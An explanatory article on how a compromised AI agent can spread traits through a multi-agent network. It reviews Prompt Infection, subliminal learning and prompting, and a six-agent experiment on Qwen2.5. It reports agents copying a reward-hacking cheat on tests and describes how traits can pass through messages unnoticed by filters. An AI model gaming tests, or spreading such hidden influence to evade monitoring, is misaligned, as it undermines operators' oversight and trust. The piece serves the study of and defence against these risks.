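# How one compromised AI agent can spread misaligned traits through a network, and why checks on messages miss it

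## Agents, messages and what it means to compromise one

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together by exchanging messages or sharing files. Each agent is a language model with instructions, tools and often a memory. People use such groups to write software, hunt for security flaws and gather research, and the groups are getting large. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of up to 80 agents that coordinated through a shared forum. Because the agents act on what they read from one another, tampering with one may change how the rest behave.

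The change can be hard to see in the messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) put six copies of a small language model in a line, each writing only to the next. They privately instructed the first to favour a certain three-digit number. It praised the number to its neighbour, and the conversation continued down the line. The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal. Averaged over the ten numbers they tried, the agent two steps from the altered one answered "lion" about five times as often as it did after similar conversations about random numbers. No message in the conversations they counted had mentioned a lion, and that agent had the standard instructions for a helpful assistant.

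A preference for lions is harmless, and the effect on truthfulness, which the team also tested, was much weaker. But an operator who read every message in that chain would have seen some odd talk about a number and had no reason to suspect that anything else had changed.

### What a language model does with a message

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit or two, a comma. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. In symbols, the model supplies

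P(next token | all tokens so far)

and everything an agent writes or does comes out of repeated draws from it.

Suppose the sequence ends with "My favourite animal is the", and the model gives "lion" a probability of 0.1%. If something earlier in the text raises that to 1%, the preference has grown tenfold, but a person who asks the question once will almost certainly notice nothing. To detect shifts of this size, researchers ask the same question hundreds of times and count the answers, or they read the probabilities directly. They usually report the probabilities as logarithms (log-probabilities) because the raw values can be tiny.

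A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the long lists of numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to its output (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). With the same weights, a different text produces different activations and therefore different output probabilities. A message can therefore change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

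A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. For an agent, that set includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of tools the agent has used, and any notes it wrote to a memory file and has since read back. The same guide defines agents as language models that use tools on their own in a loop. Each turn of the loop adds text that affects the next.

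Operators set out an agent's role and rules in a system prompt, a block of text at the start of the context. Messages from users or other agents come afterwards. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than these messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out one such ranking, the Chain of Command, for deciding which instructions apply. This helps when a message contains an order that conflicts with the operator's. It's much less clear how it could help with the number and the lions, because the message gives no instruction about animals. The model still processes the system prompt and the message as tokens in one sequence, and both feed the same calculation.

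### Who can write to whom

*INFA-Guard*, a defence for multi-agent systems, starts from a compact description of what it defends. *INFA-Guard* (2026) treats an agent as a bundle of four things (a base model, a role, a memory and some tools) and the system as a graph, in which an arrow from agent j to agent i means that j can send messages to i. Leaving aside the agent's own role and memory, its output is then

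Rᵢ = LLM(Q ∪ {Rⱼ : j can send to i})

where Q is the task and each Rⱼ is the output of a colleague. The expression gives agent j no way to reach into agent i's weights or system prompt. Whatever passes between them has to pass as input.

The pattern of arrows is called the topology, and three layouts recur in the experiments. In a chain, each agent writes to the next. In a hub layout, also called a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not write to each other. In a fully connected layout, every agent can write to every other. A hop is one transmission from one agent to the next. With six agents, the greatest distance between any two is five hops in a chain, two in a hub layout and one in a fully connected layout.

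Working systems often mix these patterns. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as a typical hub: a lead agent sends one subagent to look for security holes, another to check test coverage and others to check style and architecture, then combines their reports. A security finding that affects the architecture can reach the architecture subagent only through the lead agent. According to the guide, details often get lost or summarised away after several handoffs. This makes the system's work worse, but it also hinders any attack that depends on exact wording.

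Agents can also communicate through a shared store instead of sending messages to each other directly. In the guide's example, four agents read academic papers, industry reports, patent filings and the news respectively, and each writes its findings where the others can read them immediately. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists this shared message pool as one of four typical structures, alongside layered, centralised and decentralised ones. A trait can spread through a shared pool much as it would through a fully connected network, since one entry can reach every agent that reads it.

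### What the attacker controls

An agent is compromised when an attacker has altered its instructions, memory or inputs. The usual assumption is that the attacker controls one such agent and nothing else. In the lion experiment, Weckbecker and colleagues wrote the first agent's system prompt and the opening message that told it to share its enthusiasm. They did not change the model's weights and had no special access to the later agents.

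*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's limits in more detail. The attacker steers an agent by prompting it, and can make it insistent and authoritative. The attacker cannot rewrite other agents' instructions or add or cut links in the network, and its agent must keep to the message format and wait its turn. The attacker may know how the agents communicate and what the system is for, but not the other agents' system prompts or the overall layout of the network. Its agent runs on a model no more capable than the other agents' models.

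Assuming an attacker can edit a system prompt grants them a lot of power, because anyone who can do that to a company's agent already has some inside access. Weckbecker and colleagues suspect that a planted message would be enough, since the later agents in their chain received only messages, but they left that experiment for future work. The more natural way in is through agents that deal with the outside world. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues point out in *Mind Viruses* (2026) that these are a small fraction of the agents in a large collaboration, and the only ones outsiders can reach. The agents deeper in may have more responsibility and access, but an attacker can get to them only if the outward-facing agents pass something on.

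There is some reason to expect that they will. Anthropic's researchers gave models reports from four sources, one of which regularly lied. Newer models made better decisions than older ones, but the researchers still judged that agents have had little exposure to deceptive senders and have few defences against them.

### Four routes

A trait can get from one agent to another in at least four ways.

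- By explicit instruction: a message orders the receiving agent to put false figures in its reports and to pass the order on.
- By persuasion: an agent argues to its teammates that whales deserve their help, and they take up the cause and start recruiting others.
- By example: an agent opens the team's shared record, sees that a colleague passed a faulty test by cheating and that the system accepted the work, and does the same.
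- Through words unrelated to the trait: an agent talks about a number, and its neighbour becomes fonder of lions.

The whales come from experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, and the accepted cheat comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid's agents kept the same weights, and their instructions forbade the cheat throughout.

For anyone trying to stop them, the main difference between the routes is how much of the trait appears in the text. An instruction names the behaviour that the attacker wants. Persuasion has to name the cause, and usually discusses it at length. An example contains the behaviour itself, here a few lines of code, without urging anyone to copy it. When the message consists of unrelated words, even a careful reader would learn nothing about lions from it.

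Real cases can mix these categories. The ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred for their ability to spread also included instructions for each new host to pass them on, so they combined persuasion with instruction. In the lion experiment, the first agent openly promoted its number, but the preference for lions spread without being mentioned. Papadopoulos and colleagues also treat separately the systems whose shared memory stores incoming text word for word. In those systems, the software does the copying, and no agent has to adopt anything.

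### Prompt Infection, the case that filters were built for

Explicit instruction has the longest history of the four. In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that a model will read. This was already a familiar problem for single agents when Lee and Tiwari (2024) extended it to groups, in an attack they called Prompt Infection.

The attack starts when an agent reads a contaminated document and follows an instruction planted in it. The instruction also requires the agent to copy the instruction into whatever it passes to the next agent, which does the same. Lee and Tiwari compared this to a computer virus. They tested it on agents working in a pipeline and on a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are both old models now.

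The attack works because of a weakness that Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call instruction boundary collapse, in which the model fails to separate instructions from the content it is supposed to process. A person can distinguish the request "summarise this document" from a command buried in the document, but the model receives both in one sequence of tokens and must rely solely on its training to identify which tokens are instructions.

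An attack of this type gives a defender several ways to detect it. The instruction has to state what the attacker wants clearly enough for the next model to follow, which generally makes it clear enough for a monitor to recognise. Since it spreads by copying itself, a defender who finds it in one message can search for it in the rest. Lee and Tiwari noted that attack prompts of this kind often appear openly in the text, where a detector can find them. Developers responded to this problem with filters that scan messages between agents for malicious content and with attempts to mark off instructions from data, both of which are sensible defences against it. These defences have much less to detect when a trait spreads by example, and hardly anything when it spreads through words unrelated to it.

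### A trait is more than one bad action

Prompt Infection mostly spreads actions rather than traits. An agent that leaks a file because a message ordered it to has done harm, but it may behave well on the next task once the order is gone from its context. A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence of a misaligned trait, because agents draw their words at random from a distribution, and any of them will occasionally name an unusual animal or get an easy question wrong.

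A trait is a lasting tendency, such as a preference, untruthfulness or a readiness to cheat. It is misaligned when it goes against what the system's operators want. To show that a trait has passed between agents, a researcher needs many answers from the receiving agent and a baseline, which is how the same agent behaves before, or without, the messages under study. The choice of baseline matters because Weckbecker and colleagues found that talking about almost any number could change how often their agents named an animal. The fivefold figure for the lions therefore compares the chosen numbers with random ones.

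The best sign of a trait is that it appears in a situation unrelated to the original message. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second programming problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. This suggests that the agents were doing more than copying a single act.

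When Vaid gave the second problem to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%, not far above the comparison rate of 32%. The weights were the same in every condition, so the tendency must have depended on the text of the earlier conversation, and it mostly disappeared without that text. For traits picked up from messages, "lasting" therefore means lasting as long as the relevant text stays in the context or is added back. Agents that keep memory files can add it back themselves. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the ideas survived context resets because the agents had written them into their own notes.

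## How unrelated words can shift a model's preferences

The lion experiment grew out of research on subliminal learning. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported and named this effect, in which a language model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait from it even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Most explanations of why a number might increase a model's preference for lions were first proposed for subliminal learning. Some of them apply only to training, so an explanation of one effect may not explain the other.

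### Subliminal learning

The experiment needs two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt that professes a love of cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
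3. They train the student on the remaining replies. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal many times and count the answers.

The student often ends up with the teacher's favourite. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that Weckbecker and colleagues used for their chain of agents. The original model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. Students were then trained on 10,000 replies from a wolf-loving teacher. When they were trained and tested under Qwen's default system prompt, they named the wolf in 1% to 50% of answers, depending on the training settings. When the system prompt introduced the student as ChatGPT, the rate reached 98%. Cloud's team had seen reliable transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

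A trait normally passes from teacher to student only if the two share a base model, meaning both started from the same trained weights. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite later work in which traits passed between models with different bases when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

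Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the condition. As Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, summarise it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data is about, provided that both started from the same weights. For a squared-error loss the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is the table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A training step that shrinks this difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

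Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The input may be a list of numbers or pure noise, and the step still never leads away from the teacher. A student that started from other weights has a different J, and the guarantee is gone.

Chauhan and Shah tried this on a small image-recognition network. They trained a teacher to read handwritten digits, then trained a student to match three spare outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning, using only random noise as input. The student read digits with 54% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When they trained the teacher in larger steps, its weights ended up far from the starting weights it shared with the student. The teacher still scored 95%, but the student did no better than guessing.

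The original study tested simple traits such as favourite animals and trees, a limitation its authors acknowledged, according to Nature Asia. Dubiński and colleagues have since trained students on number sequences from a teacher that they had pushed towards cheating at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. However, they received more information than the printed numbers contain, because they learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position.

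### The same kind of effect without training

Agents don't train on the messages they exchange while they work, so a number in a message can affect an agent only as part of that agent's context.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) changed Qwen2.5-7B's favourite animal by telling it, in its system prompt, that it loved a particular number. One two-digit number raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. This technique, which they called subliminal prompting, worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas subliminal learning had worked for 7. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins and failed for bulls, dogs and lions, which Zur and colleagues took as a sign of a common cause. Weckbecker and colleagues later raised the same model's preference for lions by choosing numbers according to their measured effect. The size of the effect varied enormously between pairs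 of numbers and animals. Weckbecker and colleagues also point out that earlier work did not always report the effect of random numbers, so some of the measured rises may come from mentioning numbers at all, rather than from the particular number chosen.

Details other than numbers can also shift a model's answers. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) varied parts of a prompt that were irrelevant to the question at the end, such as the animals in a list or the phrasing of a story. Each detail slightly changed the odds of the answer. Across 16 models from several families, adding up the separate effects on a logarithmic scale typically accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Enough small changes in the same direction took a model from almost always giving one answer to almost always giving the opposite one. The same susceptibility appeared in reasoning models, which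 work through a problem in text before they answer.

Hu and colleagues formally connected subliminal learning to subliminal prompting. When the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt, training the student on the teacher's replies in effect trains the student's weights to reproduce that prompt's effect. Hu and colleagues proved that, with ideal sampling and unlimited data, no other system prompt makes the replies as probable as the teacher's own. They then searched for prompts that fitted real sets of number lists, and 18 of the 20 they recovered named the right animal. The lists therefore contain a statistical trace of the animal, which was present even in data that failed to teach a student the preference.

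That trace runs from the animal to the numbers, because the researchers begin by telling the teacher to love cats. An attacker who wants to spread a preference for lions by talking about a number also needs the link to run from the number to the animal. Zur and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would make the link work in both directions.

### Token entanglement

Their explanation concerns the last calculation a language model makes before it picks a token. By then the model has condensed its whole context into one list of numbers, the hidden state h. Each token t in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output vector uₜ, which the model learned in training. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token a score:

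zₜ = uₜ · h

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and h has only thousands of entries, so some output vectors have to overlap. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. When h moves towards one token, the scores of tokens with overlapping output vectors change too.

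Now suppose that something in the context pushes h a distance c in the direction of a number's output vector uₙ. The score of an animal a then changes by

c (uₐ · uₙ)

which is positive whenever the two vectors lean the same way. The formula is symmetrical, so a push towards the animal also raises the number. Zur and colleagues call such a pair entangled.

An invented model with four tokens and a two-entry hidden state shows the effect. The hidden state starts at (0, 2), and a push of 2 in the direction of "412" moves it to (2, 2).

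| Token | Output vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 34.5% | 2.8 | 52.4% |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 51.5% | 2.0 | 23.6% |
| 412 | (1, 0) | 0.0 | 7.0% | 2.0 | 23.6% |
| 905 | (−1, 0) | 0.0 | 7.0% | −2.0 | 0.4% |

The push towards "412" also raised the score of "owl" by 1.2, because the two vectors overlap. The score of "dog" did not change, but its probability fell by more than half because the softmax total grew. The model's most likely answer switched from "dog" to "owl". In a real model, the softmax total includes every token in the vocabulary.

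Subliminal learning would use this link twice, first in the teacher and then in the student. A teacher told to love owls gives more probability to "owl" and also to the numbers entangled with it, so those numbers appear more often in its lists. A student that learns to write those numbers more often also becomes more likely to write "owl". Prompting skips the lists and puts the number directly into the context.

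Zur and colleagues found some support for this in the data from the original study. For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the others. They also had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher generate lists without its low-probability tokens, which should include most of the entangled numbers. The share of students' answers that favoured owls dropped from 60% to about 28%, so those tokens contributed to the preference but were not its only source. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, built output vectors with a chosen amount of overlap and found that the leak into a trained student grew with the overlap.

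This explanation is incomplete for prompting, though. The formula describes what happens if h moves towards the number's output vector when the model answers a question about animals. A number in the system prompt enters at the network's input, dozens of layers before the output, and may or may not move h in that direction.

### Qwen2.5 has no three-digit tokens

A more basic difficulty is that Qwen2.5, the model in the experiments, splits numbers into single digits. Zur and colleagues call three-digit numbers tokens and report results on Qwen2.5-7B, and Weckbecker and colleagues refer to "subliminal tokens" in the same model. But *Qwen Technical Report*, the 2023 report on the first Qwen models, describes splitting numbers into single digits as a design choice, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) confirms that Qwen2.5 emits one token per digit. Newer Llama models have a single token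 for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

Qwen2.5 splits "412" into three tokens, one per digit, so the number has no output vector of its own that could overlap with the one for "owl". The numbers "124" and "241" consist of the same three tokens. Output vectors alone could at most favour certain digits, which would make all three numbers equally good carriers. Explaining why one works better than another would require looking at the earlier layers, where the model combines digits into a representation of the whole number. Those layers may well play a role, but their effect would be separate from the softmax bottleneck.

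The experimental results still hold. Weckbecker and colleagues chose numbers by their effect on the model's answers, and they measured the fivefold rise in lion answers without relying on any theory of its cause. But token entanglement, in its simple form, is not an established explanation for the result on Qwen2.5. Zur and colleagues themselves listed the behaviour of multi-token sequences as an open question.

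### How well the geometry predicts behaviour

Llama 3.1 allows a fairer test of the entanglement account because it encodes each number of up to three digits as a single token. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) ran this test on the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of the model, using 18 animals and all 1,110 such numbers.

For each animal, Velmurugan measured how closely its output vector aligned with that of each number. He then checked whether the best-aligned numbers also most increased the model's preference for the animal when a love of the number was stated in the system prompt. The correlation averaged 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger one, and it was lower in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals. This suggests that overlapping output vectors don't fully explain the effect, since even a correlation of 0.188 corresponds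 to less than 4% of the variation. In the larger model, the right animal's output vector predicted the effect only slightly better than the other animals' vectors did.

Velmurugan also looked for the point in the model where the number's influence takes hold. He ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the number. Partway through, he copied the temporary state at the answer position from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient) and let the recipient finish. He estimated how closely the final score for each animal followed the donor's number, on a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means full control.

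| Where the state was swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Halfway | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| Three quarters | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| Just before the end | 0.974 | 0.984 |

A high value near the end is unsurprising, because little computation remains after the swap. The halfway row is more informative because it shows that, in the larger model, that one state already contained most of the number's effect on the animal with half the layers left to run. The final multiplication by the output vectors may add to the effect, but the number seems to become relevant to the animal earlier. Because the swap replaces the entire state, it can't identify which features or components produce the effect.

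The experiment also included two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits as Qwen2.5 does. Velmurugan asked whether the numbers that an animal prompt makes more likely also make the animal more likely. In Llama the correlation was weak but positive, at about 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.08 in the larger. In the Qwen3 models it was about −0.05 when the probabilities of all three digits were properly combined. Averaging the scores per digit and pooling numbers of different lengths produced positive values of up to 0.23, but these came from differences between short and long numbers and vanished once he controlled for length. The result casts doubt on the claim that the link generally runs both ways, but it doesn't rule out that particular numbers shift particular preferences in Qwen models, as Zur and colleagues observed. Two small models are also too few to establish whether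 digit splitting is the cause, since Qwen3 and Llama differ in many other ways.

### Why instruction tuning matters

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, and nearly all agents run on the resulting instruction-tuned version. Chauhan and Shah compared the two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with the ratio

ρ = P(animal | a prompt professing love of a number) / P(animal | an empty prompt)

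taking the best of the numbers they tested for each animal. In the instruction-tuned model, 18 of 20 animals had a ratio above 1. In the base model, only 1 did. Yet the output vectors of the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.979. Overlapping vectors can't be sufficient on their own, since the base model had them too.

Choosing the best number for each animal makes high ratios more likely for both models, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The cause of that difference is less clear. Instruction tuning may create a specific mechanism for preferences, or a base model may not treat "you love this number" as something to act on. Chauhan and Shah suggest a prompt that mentions the number without mentioning love, which would help distinguish these explanations. The answer matters for agents because a number in an ordinary report doesn't come with a statement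 that the agent loves it. In the experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues, the first agent had explicit instructions to be enthusiastic.

Chauhan and Shah also found that the ratio makes rare animals look especially susceptible. An animal that goes from 0.001% to 0.01% has a ratio of 10, while one that goes from 10% to 20% has a ratio of 2, although the second change would affect far more answers. An animal's baseline probability seemed to explain 70% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio, but some of that relation is arithmetic, because the ratio is calculated from the baseline. When they used the difference between the two probabilities instead, the baseline explained 9%.

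Across a larger set of 56 animals, the paper reports a positive effect for 52 by the ratio and for 41 by the difference. A ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0, so the two counts must differ in something besides the measure, such as the numbers used to calculate them. The fivefold figure for lions is also a ratio, so how much it matters depends on how often the agents named lions to begin with.

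### Rival accounts of training

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the cause of subliminal learning outside the output vectors and traced it to what they call divergence tokens. Morgulis and Hewitt explain in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that when a model continues a list of numbers, several continuations are sometimes about equally plausible. At those points, a teacher that loves cats may choose a different digit from one that loves owls. Over thousands of examples, these choices add up to a signal that a student can learn. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, the student still picked up the preference. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team masked the divergence tokens in training.

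The two ideas may be compatible. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes a model that learned to prefer certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Masking the divergence tokens cut the bias to a quarter of its size, within the range of noise, while the overlap of output vectors predicted which letters transferred most strongly. But divergence tokens are positions in a training set where a biased teacher's output reveals its bias. An agent that only reads a message doesn't train on them, and no agent in the lion experiment had instructions to love lions.

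Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an account based on activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, shifts its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues ran a model with and without a prompt about loving cats and took the average difference in activations. They then did three things with the resulting vector:

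- They removed it from the teacher's activations while keeping the prompt. Students trained on the teacher's numbers no longer picked up the preference.
- They added it to a teacher that had no such prompt. Students of this teacher did pick up the preference.
- They compared it with the change that training had made to the student's activations. The two pointed in similar directions, and undoing the student's change along its own direction removed more than half of the learned preference.

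The vector also helped to predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences that the vector could bring out directly, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The vector may explain why transfer depends on a shared base model, since different models represent the same concept differently. OLMo 3's own vectors made it worse at predicting number lists that Qwen2.5 had written.

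Blank and colleagues raise an objection to token entanglement that seems hard to answer. If training merely raised the score of "cat", the student should also say "cat" more often when asked for its least favourite animal, but it never does. The student has acquired a preference for cats rather than just a tendency to say "cat".

A single vector appears not to be enough for more complicated traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained student models to imitate a small mathematical function using unrelated text. A steering vector they optimised for the task matched the student on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs it explained 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

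Nief and colleagues make the most sceptical claim, that subliminal learning is an artifact of a training shortcut. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, which limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its strength. The effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. Under Qwen's default system prompt, students named wolves in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with ordinary training of all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same with three models. It also depended on the surrounding text. Students trained under the default prompt named wolves in half their answers when that prompt was present, but in only 13% when the researchers left it out.

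Morgulis and Hewitt replied with an experiment that biased the teacher using an optimised steering vector instead of a prompt. The trait transferred under full training too, in all four models they tried. LoRA therefore isn't strictly necessary, but the experiment doesn't show that the weaker signal from a prompted teacher, the case Nief and colleagues tested, would transfer the trait without it. Hu and colleagues found that changing how the student trains could produce the effect in models that had shown none, so a failure to transfer is only weak evidence that the data lacks the signal.

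### What applies to agents that only read

The LoRA dispute doesn't apply to subliminal prompting, because reading a message adds no matrices to an agent's model. Evidence that subliminal learning is fragile in training therefore gives operators no reassurance about prompting.

Half of the steering-vector account could apply here, because it involves no training. Blank and colleagues showed that a prompt about cats works largely as if it added a fixed vector to the model's activations. A message about a number might likewise add a vector that happens to point partly in the direction of lions. This would fit Velmurugan's swaps, in which one state carried the number's influence long before the output stage, and it wouldn't require the number to be a single token. It's still a conjecture, since Blank and colleagues studied prompts that name the trait. One could test it by extracting the vectors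 for a number and for lions from the same model, removing their shared component and checking whether the number still makes lions more likely.

Some evidence suggests that the two effects should not be treated as one. Velmurugan tested whether his measurements on prompts could predict which of 16 animals had transferred in Blank and colleagues' training experiments. None of them passed the threshold he had set in advance. The overlap of output vectors came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The depth at which the swapped state took control predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.11.

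Whether prompting works only between agents that share a base model also needs separate evidence. Weckbecker and colleagues expect the link between a number and an animal to be specific to one model, so in a mixed network a number would pass the preference only to agents running that model. Using several different models would then be a partial defence. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that prompts built to sway one model often swayed others in the same direction. Their prompts combined many small cues instead of relying on one number, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but an operator has little reason to rely on a mixture of models for protection.

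## The experiment with one biased agent in a chain of six

Zur and colleagues changed a model's favourite animal by writing a number into that model's own prompt. An attacker who has compromised one agent in a group would also need the change to reach agents whose prompts the attacker can't edit. In February 2026, Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether this happens in a chain of six agents. Their experiment is still the most direct evidence that unrelated words can spread a bias through a group, and it is fairly convincing about animals. The paper's original subtitle was *Viral Misalignment via Subliminal Prompting in Multi-Agent Systems*, but the experiment shows much less than that suggests about truthfulness, the trait that operators would worry about.

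### The set-up

The six agents, numbered 0 to 5, all ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Agent 0 was the compromised one. The researchers gave it a system prompt about loving one three-digit number. The other five had a neutral prompt with instructions to consider their colleagues' input thoughtfully and form their own opinions from reasoning and evidence.

Each conversation began with a message that asked Agent 0 for its favourite number and told it to get everyone talking about that number, often and with enthusiasm. Agent 0 answered and then wrote a short order for the next agent. Agent 1 saw only that order. It replied and wrote its own order for Agent 2, and the pattern continued to the end of the chain. In a variant called the bidirectional chain, the replies then travelled back up to Agent 0, and each agent gave a final answer after reading the reply from the agent below it.

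Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal, with the conversation still in its context. They ran 20 conversations per condition and sampled 200 answers. For each of ten animals, they used the ten numbers, out of 1,000 candidates, that most increased the model's preference for that animal. They used ten random numbers as a control.

They also threw out every conversation in which an agent named the target animal, less than 1% of the total. Without this step the result would mean little, because an agent that reads the word "lion" may say "lion" for ordinary reasons. The rule would not catch a conversation that wandered off to savannas or zoos, and an agent with a new liking for lions might bring up savannas more often than other agents. But agents have little reason to mention such things when chatting about a three-digit number.

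### Why the control matters so much

The paper compares the agents' answers with two baselines, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. The first is the base rate, which is how often the model names the animal with no system prompt and no conversation. The second is how often it names the animal after a conversation about a random number.

The effects look very large compared with the base rate. At Agent 0, the chosen numbers made all ten animals come up more often, in one case by a factor of 1,600. The largest increase for lions was by a factor of 1,386. At Agent 5, eight of the ten animals still came up more often than the base rate, by a factor of up to 437.

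Most of this has little to do with which number the agents discussed. Unlike the untouched model, an agent at the end of a conversation has a system prompt and has exchanged gushing messages about a number. The prompt, the exchange itself, the gushing tone or the general topic of numbers could each change which animal it names. A conversation about a random number keeps all of these and changes only the number.

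At Agent 5, no chosen number raised any animal's rate to more than 7.2 times its average with random numbers. The animal that reached 437 times its base rate must therefore have risen at least sixtyfold from conversations about random numbers alone (437 divided by 7.2 is about 61). An attacker could have skipped the search for a special number and still obtained most of the effect.

Very low base rates also make fold-increases imprecise. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a rate can rise 1,386-fold only if it starts at about 0.07% or less. At that rate, several thousand sampled answers would contain only a few lions. If a sample happened to contain two lions instead of one, every fold-increase calculated from it would be half as large.

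### Results for the ten animals

Random numbers are therefore the right baseline. For each animal, the table shows the average over the ten chosen numbers divided by the average over the ten random ones. A value of 1.0 means the chosen numbers had no more effect than random ones.

| Animal | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
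| Orangutan | 79.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dolphin | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Giraffe | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Koala | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

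The effect spread beyond Agent 0. In 29 of the 30 combinations of agent and animal across the first three agents, the chosen numbers differed significantly from the random ones. Agents 1 and 2 had neutral prompts, so whatever changed their answers must have reached them through the messages.

The evidence is weaker further along the chain. The difference stayed significant for six of the ten animals at Agent 3, five at Agent 4 and three at Agent 5. A result counted as significant if chance would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. With ten animals tested at each agent, chance alone would produce about one false positive for every two agents. Three at Agent 5 is more than chance would usually produce, so some effect probably does reach the end of the chain, but the result for any single animal there is weak evidence.

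The paper uses lions as its main illustration, but the typical effect was smaller. Lions had the largest average rise of all ten animals at Agents 2, 3 and 5. The median animal came up 1.8 times as often at Agent 2 as after random numbers, and 1.3 times as often at Agent 5.

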